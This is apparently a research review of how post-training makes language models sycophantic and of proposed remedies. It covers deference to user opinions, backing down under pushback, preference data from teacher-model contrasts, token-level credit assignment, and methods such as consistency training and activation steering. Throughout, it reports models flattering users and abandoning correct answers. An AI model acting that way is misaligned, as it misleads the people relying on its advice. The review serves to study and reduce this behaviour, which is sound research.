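Post-training still increased deference in three model families. Some apparent deference is just the effect of mentioning a letter, since the neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor recommending B. Beyond that effect, the user's opinion or a professor's added about one logit in base models, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. In the released versions of the three families, it added two to four logits, which multiplies the odds by about 7 to 55. In the Llama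 3.1 family, which includes Tülu 3, the added amount hardly changed after post-training.

Post-training seems to make models back down in conversation. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers and almost never gave up the ones they held most firmly. Released models gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. In Tülu 3, the tendency to back down appeared at supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

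When the user's reply named an alternative, released models switched to it in 61–100% of cases, compared with 12–52% when the same words came with the original question. The base version of Llama 3.1 also switched to the named alternative on about half its answers. Tülu 3 starts from that model, and all the objections used by Yang and colleagues name a wrong answer. This makes the base model's score of 59% in their pushback test less surprising.

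### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports a much larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3. The model abandoned correct answers under pushback 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after preference training, and the rate then stayed about level.

OLMo 3's developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For about half of the pairs, nobody judged the answers at all. The developers assumed that a large model, Qwen3-32B, writes better answers than a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, and labelled them accordingly. The reward that best fits such labels is

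reward(y) = log [ P_large(y) / P_small(y) ]

Training therefore moves the student toward whatever distinguishes the large model from the small one. One difference is that Qwen3-32B backs down 22.5 times as often.

An AI judge found that the preferred answers agreed with the user's stance slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one 10.6% of the time. Yet training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the labels, so that the tiny model's answers became the preferred ones, reduced it to 0.6%. Fine-tuning the model to imitate the preferred answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did, so the contrast between the answers matters more than their content.

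The researchers trained 15 more students with other pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. But larger teachers tended to be more sycophantic, and they presumably also follow instructions better. Several of the test's challenges are orders, such as "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." A tiny model that ignores the order would count as resistant, and a student that learned to obey orders would count as sycophantic. The study doesn't separate sycophancy from obedience to orders.

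The students did not learn what they learned from people who liked being agreed with. Preference training can therefore lead to sycophancy in a way that an audit of the preferences would not detect.

### Why the results differ

The two studies of OLMo 3 used the same checkpoints but measured different things, and one found a rise of 20 points while the other found 3.3. The 20-point rise comes from multiple-choice questions that every tested model answered correctly, followed by challenges that named no alternative. Yang and colleagues' challenges all named a wrong answer, some with invented evidence, and half of them came before the model had answered. After SFT, OLMo 3 already gave in to 60.5% of those challenges, which left less room for an increase. On the medical questions, the rate was 86.7% after SFT and then fell by 4.5 points, while on the mathematics questions it rose from 46.9%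 to 53.5%.

In all three checkpoint studies, preference training made Tülu 3 slightly less likely to back down. Its preference pairs came from a varied pool of models, with GPT choosing between the answers. When the researchers replaced these pairs with answers from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate of backing down more than doubled. So the data used in preference training seem to matter more than the stage itself.

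Preference training can therefore amplify agreement, as in the standard account, but agreement begins earlier. In these open models, most of the validation that a user would notice in ordinary advice was already there after SFT. However, the largest model that was tested at every stage has 8 billion parameters, and the developers of the most widely used assistants don't release their intermediate checkpoints.

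All these results show how much a model agrees, not whether its agreement changes between the start and end of a response. The OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 checkpoints are public, so researchers could look for this change after each training stage by scoring responses sentence by sentence.

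## Does training shape the opening more than the rest?

Training could make responses drift toward the user even if it never rewarded drift. Suppose developers teach a model to open its assessments honestly, and this changes the first sentences much more than the later ones. The hot-sauce reply would then begin with the $25 loss but still end with "go for it", because the training barely changed the model's older habits in that part of the response.

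The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect, because none of the studies below scored agreement with the user at each position in a response. They examined how early in an answer a reader can tell that it is the better one, and where a trained model's word choices differ from those of the model it started as.

### Judging an answer by its beginning

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tested how much of an answer a reward model needs to learn from. They kept only the first part of each answer in a dataset of preferred and rejected answers, trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on the shortened pairs, and measured how often it picked the better answer on a standard benchmark.

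| Part of each answer used in training | Ordinary chat | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80.73% | 70.43% | 75.85% |
| First 50% | 73.18% | 77.69% | 75.88% |
| First 40% | 70.39% | 81.01% | 76.35% |
| First 33% | 58.66% | 70.64% | 70.00% |
| First 25% | 59.78% | 74.50% | 69.92% |

Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the first 40% of each answer than with full answers. Accuracy rose by more than ten points on reasoning questions but fell by more than ten on ordinary chat, the category closest to advice.

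The drop in chat accuracy was unusual. With three other datasets, one of them written by people, keeping only the first 40% of each answer changed chat accuracy by between −2.7 and +1.3 points. Some of the variation may be chance, since there is no obvious reason why the first 25% of an answer would teach more about reasoning than the first 33%.

Qi and colleagues also used the shortened pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, and had GPT-4o compare its answers with a standard set. After a correction for length, the model won 21.45% of comparisons before this training and 24.90% after training on full answers. Training on the first 40% worked almost as well (24.85%), but training on the first 25% gave no benefit (21.13%). "Early" therefore means something like the first half of an answer, much more than its opening sentence.

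No one appears to have repeated the experiment with much larger models, but Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, studied a closely related question using the same main dataset. Developers normally train reward models to give a score only at the last token, and Nikulkov found that these models' scores halfway through an answer are often no better than guessing. Nikulkov therefore trained reward models to predict the final score at every token. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, picked the preferred answer 88.9% of the time from the first half of each answer and 93.6% from full answers. The gap was much wider for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters (63.5% and 84.2%).

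A large reward model can learn most of what it needs from the first half of a response, but reading the second half eliminated about two fifths of the largest model's mistakes.

The beginning of an answer can also predict the judges' preference without causing it. An answer with a better first half usually has a better second half too, so the first half would often identify the preferred answer even if the judges cared only about the second. Training a reward model on only the last 40% of each answer would show whether beginnings are more informative than endings.

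### Where the trained model differs from the old one

Another way to look for uneven training is to compare a model, token by token, with the version it started from. Both receive the same prompt and preceding text, and the KL divergence at each position measures how much their next-token probabilities differ.

Qi and colleagues measured the divergence between an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after DPO, using 1,000 instructions. It was highest in the early tokens and much lower later. Shao, Li and colleagues (*Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, 2025) found the same decline in DPO versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral-NeMo.

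Divergence from the original model is often concentrated early in the response after preference training, but other kinds of training can leave different patterns. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba used a similar measure to study mathematical reasoning, mainly in 32-billion-parameter models. After reinforcement learning, the divergence was largest near the start, smaller in the middle and slightly larger again at the end. After SFT, it was larger throughout, though there was still a peak near the start. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that a method for training reasoning models on safety kept the divergence high throughout responses to safety prompts.

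The averages can also hide important changes. In one model, the Qwen team found almost no difference at more than 98% of token positions, but large differences at scattered positions in individual responses. When the team let the original model choose about 5% of the tokens, at places where it disagreed with the trained model, accuracy fell from about 25% to about 8%. Similarly, an average close to zero late in a response could hide a change in the few words that give the recommendation.

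### What low divergence late in a response means

Training can change how responses end even when divergence near the end is low. Low divergence there means that the old model, given the new model's opening, would continue in much the same way. In an invented example, a reply to the hot-sauce user opens with either an objection or praise, and ends with either firm advice or "go for it". Training changes only how often the model opens with an objection, but this can also change how often it ends with firm advice if the ending depends on the opening.

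| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with an objection | 20% | 90% |
| Ends firmly, if it opened with an objection | 70% | 70% |
| Ends firmly, if it opened with praise | 10% | 10% |
| Ends firmly overall | 22% | 64% |
| Opens with an objection but ends with "go for it" | 6% | 27% |

The KL divergence is about 1.15 at the opening and zero at the ending. Firm endings have still become nearly three times as common, because they follow from better openings.

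The last row shows how such training could also produce drift. Replies that start with an objection and end with encouragement have become more than four times as common because the model opens with more objections. It still abandons 30% of them, but it is no more likely to do so than before. A researcher who measured only drift would conclude that training had made the model worse, while one who counted only final recommendations would find a big improvement.

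Qi and colleagues found some evidence that a trained opening also improves the rest of the answer. They let the DPO model write the first tokens and the old model write the rest. For the same total divergence from the old model, these answers earned higher reward scores than answers produced by blending the two models' probabilities throughout. The experiment measured reward, so it doesn't show whether the old model's endings agreed with the user more.

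High divergence late in a response can also be misleading. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, points out that a model uses the same parameters at every position. A training change that improves the opening can therefore also alter later word choices without improving them.

### Predictable text teaches little

The arithmetic of imitation training gives one reason to expect early concentration. Let z_i be the logit that the model gives to token i. SFT lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the target, the token that comes next in the example answer:

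loss = −log P(target) = −z_target + log Σ_i exp(z_i)

The derivative with respect to the target's own logit is

∂loss / ∂z_target = −1 + exp(z_target) / Σ_i exp(z_i) = P(target) − 1

Training moves the logit in the opposite direction, so the upward push is 1 − P(target). The push is 0.90 if the model gave the target a probability of 0.10, but only 0.05 if the probability was 0.95.

Suppose the model usually opens with praise, and the training example opens with "This business would lose $25 on every customer". The first few words are unexpected, so training on them changes the model strongly. Once the example has stated the loss, the model may already expect the explanation that follows, so training on that part changes it very little. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proves that both SFT and DPO have weak gradients at late positions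 if the continuation is almost certain, but notes that open-ended language spreads probability over many equivalent continuations. In the 1,000 samples that Shao and colleagues examined, the average probability of the next token rose to about 0.9 late in the response.

The rest of the answer still matters, because small pushes on many tokens can add up to as much as large pushes on a few. In a 200-token answer, ten opening tokens at a probability of 0.10 get a combined push of 9.0, and the other 190 tokens, at 0.95, get a combined push of 9.5. These totals are only a rough guide, because the pushes apply to different words in different contexts.

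The words that decide what the user should do can also have probabilities well below an average of 0.9. After "So my advice is to", a model might give "go" a probability of 0.6 and "wait" a probability of 0.3. If the example answer continues with "wait", the push is 0.7, whether the phrase comes in the second sentence or the twentieth. Ordinary prose has choices like this in every paragraph, such as whether to raise another objection or move on to packaging. The derivation therefore explains why late tokens teach little when an answer follows automatically from its opening, as a short refusal might, but it gives much less reason to expect this in advice.

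The Qwen team's results fit this more limited conclusion. SFT changed the model's word choices throughout the response. If it taught the model almost nothing after the opening, the later word choices should have changed little.

### One score for the whole answer

Reinforcement learning has a separate problem. A reward model reads a complete answer and gives it one score, and training has to work out which words earned that score. In a widely used method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and an answer with reward r gets the credit

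A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* that every token in the answer gets this same credit. If the hot-sauce reply scores above average because it mentioned the $25 loss, training reinforces "go for it" along with the objection.

Some other methods train a second model to predict the final score from the text so far, which could give each token its own credit. But *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that when those predictions are poor, most tokens in an answer are still likely to get credit with the same sign.

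Shared credit can also discourage a good opening. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 wrong answers to mathematics problems that a model wrote during training. Of these, 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error, and on average the error came after 34% of the steps. Ordinary training discourages those correct steps just as much as the mistakes. Similarly, if a reward model gave the hot-sauce reply a low score for its ending, training would also discourage the accurate objection at the start.

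### Does the shared credit average out?

Over many answers, the misplaced credit can cancel out. Suppose the model opens with the $25 loss, then closes with "go for it" 80% of the time and "keep your job" 20% of the time. The reward model gives the complete replies 6 and 7 points respectively, and the average for the group, which includes some vaguer replies, is 4. If we leave out the division by the standard deviation and treat each closing as a single token, the credits are +2 and +3.

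When the model writes "go for it", the push on that closing is the credit multiplied by one minus its probability, 2 × 0.2 = +0.4. When it writes "keep your job" instead, "go for it" gets a push of −3 × 0.8 = −2.4. The average push on "go for it" is

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−2.4) = −0.16

Four updates out of five reinforce the flattering close, but the fifth more than cancels them. Multiplying p(1 − p) by the difference between the two scores gives the same result: 0.8 × 0.2 × (6 − 7) = −0.16. The credit for the opening cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

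In practice, the averaging may take a long time. If a group contains four replies that open with the loss, there is a 41% chance that all four close with "go for it". The group then contains no evidence that a firmer close would have scored higher, and the flattering close gets credit whenever those replies score higher than the vaguer ones. With DPO on a fixed dataset, more training may not help. If the preferred answers nearly always combine an accurate opening with a warm close, you can't tell from the data which of the two made them better.

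Hu and colleagues found that models trained on general-purpose instructions do measurably worse when every token gets the same credit. They gave more credit to the tokens that seemed most likely to improve the reward, and this beat GRPO in all four of their tests, on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The next section discusses rewarding individual sentences as a remedy.

Suppose instead that the reward model gives 6 points to both replies. The average push on the closing is then zero, however long training continues. Young proves a general version of this. Let h_t be the expected final score given the text up to token t. The expected gradient from position t is

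G_t = E[ Cov( h_t, ∇ log P(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁) ) ]

The covariance measures whether tokens that become more likely also lead to better scores. If the opening already determines the score, no later token can change h_t, so the covariance is zero.

Young developed the argument to explain why safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, where a refusal may settle whether the response is harmful. The opening of an assessment is less likely to settle its score. Nikulkov's largest model improved with the second half, which suggests that later text often affects the score, even in general preference data.

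A reward model that is sensitive to the ending could still favour the wrong one. If it gave 7 points to the flattering close and 6 to the firm one, the average push would be +0.16. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that human raters scored longer answers higher and answers with more refusal or disclaimer language lower. Some raters may react to a warning about a business plan much as they do to a refusal. A reward for length could also train the language model to keep writing after it has no more objections to raise.

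### Are the older habits more agreeable?

Researchers have shown that the first half of an answer is often enough to predict which answer people prefer, and that several preference-trained models differ most from their earlier versions near the start of a response. Later sentences may drift toward agreeing with the user as a result, but this is an inference, and it holds only if the habits behind those sentences favour the user more than the trained opening does.

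How encouraging the later text is depends on which earlier model it resembles. In the small open models tested after each training stage, SFT had already produced most of the validation found in ordinary advice, and base models validated users much less. If preference training then taught a model to open with objections but barely changed the rest, the later sentences could remain as encouraging as they were after SFT. Later sentences that stayed closer to the base model's might be less encouraging than the opening.

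If training mainly affects the opening of a response, the response could even agree with the user less as it goes on. Some preference datasets slightly favour answers that validate the user, and training on them would then add validation mostly at the start. The hot-sauce reply might begin by praising the user's palate and mention the $25 loss only later, where that training has less influence.

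## How can a model be trained to hold its position from start to finish?

If training mostly improves the opening of a response, more of the same training may not stop the hot-sauce reply from ending with "go for it". A remedy has to address whatever makes the later sentences shift toward agreement, and the proposed remedies address different causes.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Tested on sycophancy? |
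|---|---|---|
| Consistency training | The user's opinion in the prompt | Yes |
| Rewards for sentences or tokens | One score for the whole answer | No |
| Recovery examples | Concessions already in the text | No |
| Training over several turns | Repeated pushback | Yes |
| Choosing SFT data | Agreeable habits learned by imitation | Partly |
| Correction during writing | A shift that has already begun | Yes |

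Most of the tests use short questions with checkable answers. None shows how agreement changes from early to late in a long written answer, so the case for using these remedies against drift still rests mostly on reasoning about how they work.

### Answering as if the user had no opinion

In consistency training, a model learns to answer the same way with and without a cue that should make no difference. Chua and colleagues introduced a version for biases such as sycophancy in 2024, called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, describe the procedure:

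1. Take a clean prompt, such as the hot-sauce figures with a request for an assessment, and make a second version that adds the user's opinion.
2. Let the model answer the clean prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model to give that same answer to the version with the opinion.

Nobody has to write an ideal answer, because the model supplies its own. Irpan and colleagues compared BCT with a method of their own, activation consistency training (ACT), which works on the model's internal activations h while it reads the prompt. ACT minimises

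loss = average over layers l and tokens t of ‖h_{t,l}(with opinion) − h_{t,l}(clean)‖²

where t covers only the closing tokens that the two prompts share. The researchers also tried DPO, with the clean answer as the preferred one and the answer to the opinionated prompt as the rejected one. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong option that a user had suggested on multiple-choice questions.

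| Model | No extra training | BCT | ACT | DPO | SFT on an older model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% | 81.4% |

BCT helped every model, though the gain was only about three points in Gemini, the one closest to a commercial assistant. ACT's gain in Gemini was within the margin of error, and DPO made Gemini much worse.

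ACT trains only on the prompt, which could be a weakness in long answers. Before developing it, the researchers ran a small model on a prompt containing a user's suggested answer and replaced its activations with those from the same prompt without the suggestion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. They attribute the remaining 14% either to ordinary mistakes or to the model attending to the suggestion while writing its answer, after the replacement had stopped. A long answer gives the model many more chances to attend to the suggestion.

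BCT has a different gap. The model only practises continuing good answers, so if it makes a concession in real use, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model practise on its own text. The model being trained (the student) answers the prompt with the opinion. A frozen copy of the original model (the teacher) reads the clean prompt and the student's answer, and gives a probability for every token the student wrote. The difference at token t is

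δ_t = log P_student(y_t | prompt with opinion, earlier text) − log P_teacher(y_t | clean prompt, earlier text)

and training reduces the average difference. Suppose the student has written "So my advice is to" and gives "go" a probability of 0.6, while the teacher gives it 0.3. Then δ is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes "go" less likely. This signal reaches every position, including the last sentence.

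But the teacher also reads the student's earlier text. If the student has already written that advertising costs often fall, the teacher may also give "go" a higher probability, even though it never sees the user's opinion. The two probabilities are then closer, and the student learns less from the end of its response.

Across three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, the share of answers that matched the user's wrong suggestion fell from 15.4% to 8.1% with the on-policy version and to 11.2% with the fine-tuning version. Much of the remaining 8.1% is probably ordinary error, since adding the suggestion made models choose that option only 1 to 3 points more often. The on-policy version takes more computation, because the student has to write new answers at every step and the teacher has to score them, but it did less damage to other abilities. The fine-tuning version lowered gpt-oss-20b's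 scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while the on-policy version stayed within about 7 points of the original. The training and test questions had the same multiple-choice format, so the results don't show whether the training would carry over to advice.

Even perfect consistency would remove only the agreement that the user's opinion adds. In the earlier example with a control prompt, that agreement accounted for 0.8 points of the 2.0-point rise, so the other 1.2 points would remain.

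Consistency training could also make a model worse if the clean answers are bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. To produce sycophancy, they fine-tuned models to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, and the models then confirmed wrong answers too. ACT increased this sycophancy by 18.8 points on average and BCT by 10.0, though BCT's effect changed direction between runs often enough that it could be due to chance.

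Africa and Mani suggest that their models were already sycophantic on clean prompts, so training copied the sycophancy, whereas Irpan and colleagues started from models that usually answered clean prompts well. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the clean prompt in the published example only asks for a greatest common divisor and contains no user answer to confirm. Consistency training may also be less risky for instruction-tuned models. In the Llama 3.1 models, it raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average when the researchers started from base models and hardly changed it when they started from instruction-tuned ones.

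For the hot-sauce business, this means checking the answer the model gives to the user who has no opinion before using it as a training target. If that answer also ends with "go for it", consistency training will reinforce that ending.

### Scoring sentences as well as whole answers

Sentence-level rewards address the problem that one score for a whole answer reinforces its good and bad parts alike. In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025), a reward model gives a running score at the end of each sentence, and a sentence's own reward is the change it causes:

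reward(cᵢ) = R(x, c₁, …, cᵢ) − R(x, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and cᵢ is the i-th sentence. The training data say only which of two complete answers people preferred, so the model combines the sentence rewards into a total, using weights that it also learns. The weights are necessary because with equal ones, the intermediate scores would cancel out and leave an ordinary whole-answer reward model.

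During reinforcement learning, each sentence gets credit for its own reward and the rewards of all later sentences. The example below uses invented scores and leaves out the weights to show how this might work for the hot-sauce reply.

| Sentence | Running score | Own reward | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. $25 loss per customer | 3.0 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| 2. Advertising costs often fall | 2.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
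| 3. How subscription boxes ship | 2.6 | +0.1 | −1.5 |
| 4. Praise for the sauce | 2.0 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| 5. "Go for it" | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

A single score would have given every sentence +1.0. Here only the opening gets +1.0, and the remark about advertising costs gets the largest penalty because everything that followed counts against it.

On a standard benchmark, this reward model picked the better answer 2.7% more accurately than one that scores whole answers. The researchers trained it on general preference data and did not test for sycophancy. If the people who gave the preferences liked encouraging endings, the fifth sentence would get a positive reward, and the model would learn to flatter more efficiently under the finer scoring.

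Two methods from 2026 keep the ordinary reward model and divide its score afterwards. *S2T-RLHF* replaces each sentence with several variants, measures how much the score changes, and uses those changes to divide the total among the sentences. It then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. The paper argues that dividing the score directly among tokens can amplify noise, because people's preferences concern whole answers and a single token often means little.

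Hu and colleagues assign credit directly to tokens. They calculate how the reward model's score would respond to small changes in each token's probability, then give more credit to tokens where the planned update should raise the score most. This takes one extra backward pass through the reward model per answer, which probably requires less compute than scoring several variants of every sentence. But the reward model and the model being trained must divide text into the same tokens, and the calculation is only a local approximation.

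When an answer earns credit overall, both methods also reward its ending, even if the ending is bad. S2T-RLHF gives every sentence a positive share of the total, and Hu and colleagues multiply the answer's credit by positive weights that average 1. If the hot-sauce reply scores above the group average, "go for it" may get less credit than the opening, but it still gets some. These methods could slow the learning of a bad ending, but only comparison with other answers would reverse it. Both papers concern general preferences, and neither tests sycophancy.

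In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu and colleagues give separate credit to the correct and incorrect parts of a mathematical answer. When an answer is wrong, a second model finds the first incorrect step. The steps before it receive a partial reward α, and everything from the error onwards receives none. If α is 0.5 and the group's average reward is 0.4, subtracting the average gives the correct steps a credit of +0.1 and the rest −0.4.

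For the hot-sauce reply, this method would keep the objection and discourage everything from the second sentence on. A judge would have to find the first sentence that concedes more than the facts support, which is harder than finding a mistake in algebra. Graders that researchers have validated only on whole responses may not be able to do this.

### Practising the recovery

Recovery examples begin with a passage that already contains concessions and train the model to return to the accurate judgement. Irpan and colleagues suggest adapting a technique from safety training, in which a refusal starts partway through a harmful answer. For sycophancy, the good answer would start at a random position in the sycophantic one. They did not test this adaptation, and no study of it appears to exist.

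An example for the hot-sauce business could look like this. The prompt contains the user's figures and says that the user is certain the business will succeed. The answer already contains this passage:

"This business would lose $25 on every customer. Still, advertising costs often fall once a brand is known, and your friends clearly love the sauce."

The model then learns to continue with:

"Neither point changes the figures yet. Advertising would have to drop from $70 to below $45 per customer before you stopped losing money on each sale. I would keep your job for now and spend $500 to find out whether you can reach new customers for less than $45 each."

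If the soft passage ends at token m, the loss should count only what comes after it:

loss = −Σ_{t>m} log P(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁)

If the model were also trained on the soft passage, it would learn to make the concession as well as to recover from it. Random splicing can also cause repetition, since the good answer might start with "This business would lose $25" two sentences after the model has already said so. A continuation written for the passage reads better but takes more work.

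These examples could train late positions more strongly than ordinary examples do, because the model gives the correct continuation of a soft passage a low probability. If it gives "Neither" a probability of 0.05, the gradient on that token's logit has a magnitude of 0.95, even though the token comes in the third sentence.

A model trained only on such examples might learn to contradict any friendly sentence, so the set also needs examples in which the concession is right. In one, the user could report that a recent campaign brought in 400 customers at $30 each. The business would then make $15 per customer before other costs, so the answer should build on the good news. The set should also include complete answers that hold their position throughout.

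Training over several turns works in a similar way, with the user pushing back between the model's first answer and its next. One reason to include it separately is that Chen and colleagues found that "Are you sure?" acts through largely different attention heads from a stated opinion, so learning to ignore one may not protect against the other. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested existing training methods in two-turn conversations and found that they often reduced justified changes of mind along with unsupported ones. Two-turn tests reveal little about how a model will behave by the tenth turn, and a model that keeps its position across turns could still soften it within each reply.

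### Choosing what the model imitates

Small open models already show most of their validation of users after SFT, so the SFT data are an obvious place to intervene. Irpan and colleagues describe an earlier approach that adds synthetic examples in which the user's opinion is unrelated to the truth, so that a model can't do well by agreeing. It is hard to extend to advice because it needs questions with known answers.

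The model that writes the training answers also matters. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on suitable answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on questions without any suggestion fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it became more sycophantic. BCT, which used Gemini's own answers, left accuracy at 89.1%.

Training a model on its own answers may still make it more sycophantic, because developers usually select which answers to use. In Africa and Mani's deliberately sycophantic models, training on a single unselected answer per prompt lowered sycophancy by 0.7 points. Training on the answer the model was most confident in raised it by 4.2 points, and training on drafts the model had been asked to improve raised it by 7.8. Sycophancy also rose when an outside reward model chose the answers. The size of these effects is uncertain, because the paper reports a statistically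 significant difference from unselected training for only one method, a filter that keeps answers that agree across formats.

Nobody appears to have filtered SFT data by how the answers end. A filter that scores whole answers could easily keep an example that opens with a serious objection and closes with unjustified encouragement, and the model would then learn that pattern. Scoring the final third separately would catch such examples, but only with a good judge. Maths problems came top in Yang and colleagues' search for agreeable training data, and removing them would do little for the hot-sauce user.

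### Correction during writing

Developers can also leave the model's parameters alone and intervene while it writes. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MONICA*, built a system that does this in reasoning traces. They had another model divide traces into early, middle and late stages and extract sentences that favoured or resisted a wrong suggestion. From these they built 4,000 examples, half of them sycophantic, and trained a probe of the same form as Duszenko's. Its output is the drift score, which runs from 0 to 1. The system calculates it after every few sentences, using the average activation over the last tokens of that stretch. Short stretches work better than whole traces, where a few sycophantic sentences get lost among many neutral ones. When the highest score among the monitored layers passes a threshold, the system sets a new steering strength:

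α′ = α_min + (α_max − α_min) × average drift score

If the strength can range from 1 to 5 and the average score is 0.75, the new strength is 4. The system then shifts the activations along Ψ, which is the average activation for sycophantic examples minus the average for the others. The published formula adds α′Ψ, but Ψ points toward sycophancy, so either the strengths are negative in practice or the sign in the formula is wrong.

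The table compares MONICA with four alternatives in cases where the user suggested a wrong answer. The figures are averages over three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. AIME is a mathematics competition, and MMLU covers general knowledge.

| Method | AIME: correct | AIME: sided with user | MMLU: correct | MMLU: sided with user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONICA | 43.8% | 13.7% | 42.7% | 34.2% |
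| Majority vote of five answers | 33.3% | 4.6% | 42.6% | 37.9% |
| Asking the model to reflect | 36.8% | 12.6% | 37.9% | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 29.4% | 9.4% | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Steering with a persona vector | 32.8% | 8.3% | 39.7% | 36.8% |

MONICA produced the most correct answers on both tests. On AIME it also agreed with the user most often, so it must have reduced the number of other wrong or missing answers. That is useful, but unexpected from a system that mainly suppresses agreement.

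The study also scored reasoning and final answers separately for one model on MMLU. When the prompt included a user's suggestion, MONICA raised the share of correct final answers from 38.1% to 43.6%. The share of reasoning traces that reached the correct answer rose less, from 22.6% to 24.5%. With another kind of cue, the traces got slightly worse. The paper used the early, middle and late stages to build the training examples and does not report results for each stage.

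Someone would have to train a new probe to use such a system on advice. A typical sycophantic sentence in a trace gives the user's choice of C as the reason to answer C. The remark that advertising costs often fall contains no such obvious sign of sycophancy.

Chen and colleagues intervened more precisely by switching off the attention heads that carry the user's opinion. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off a few heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely reduced accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. In the Mistral and Gemma models, the opinion was spread across more heads. Mostly the same heads mattered when the model answered in its own words instead of choosing a letter, though the measurement covered only the answer's first token. The heads presumably also carry correct opinions, so switching them off could make the model ignore a user who is right.

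Nguyen and colleagues steer the model using the prompt tokens that contributed most to a sycophantic answer. They run the prompt with and without those tokens, average the difference in activations over many examples, and add a multiple of this average to the model's activations when it answers new questions. In the most successful case, the share of answers that followed a fictitious expert's wrong claim fell from 96% to 25%.

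There are two reasons to be careful with that figure. First, the vector represents the influence of the tokens that produced the agreement, so one would expect the method to subtract it, but the published formula adds it. Second, with four options, a model answering at random would also match the expert 25% of the time, so only the share of correct answers can show whether steering restored the model's judgement or just disrupted it.

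Bohacek and colleagues tested steering on open-ended replies, which are closer to ordinary advice. They suppressed the internal features that grew steadily stronger as answers became more sycophantic. The steered model validated users less, answered more directly and questioned their framing more than it did under comparable methods. But each reply received only one overall score, and the features tracked flattery much better than agreement with false claims. Suppressing them might remove the praise for the user's palate without restoring the $25 loss to the answer.

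A simpler correction is to delete everything from the sentence where the model began to shift toward the user's view, and have it write the rest again. In the hot-sauce example, 30% of continuations from the first sentence recommend going ahead, compared with 85% from the second. Suppose a judge rejects every ending that recommends going ahead and allows three attempts. All three attempts would fail in about 3% of cases when restarting after the first sentence, and in about 61% when restarting after the second. Deleting only the obviously bad sentence at the end would therefore achieve little.

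The nearest evidence comes from mathematics, where Liu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 30 competition questions. For the wrong answers, they kept the steps before the first error and sampled 32 new continuations from there. On 8 questions, all 32 original answers were wrong, but at least one continuation was right.

Some of that success comes from the extra attempts. A question with 32 wrong answers could get up to 1,024 continuations. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a question on each attempt would have a 94% chance of failing 32 times in a row, but an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. A fair test would give full restarts the same number of attempts.

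Rewriting also delays the answer, because the system must hold back text until the judge has checked it. Adding a correction after the concession would avoid the delay but may work less well. In Shnaidman's tests, retractions worked less well than deletions, but those tests concerned the user's messages, so applying the result to the model's own text is only a guess.

### Holding firm without ignoring good arguments

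A model that never changes its position would pass most tests of sycophancy, but it would be a bad adviser. It would keep telling the hot-sauce user about a $25 loss even after the user had cut advertising costs to $30. It would also stick to its own mistakes, including any it made in the first sentence of an answer.

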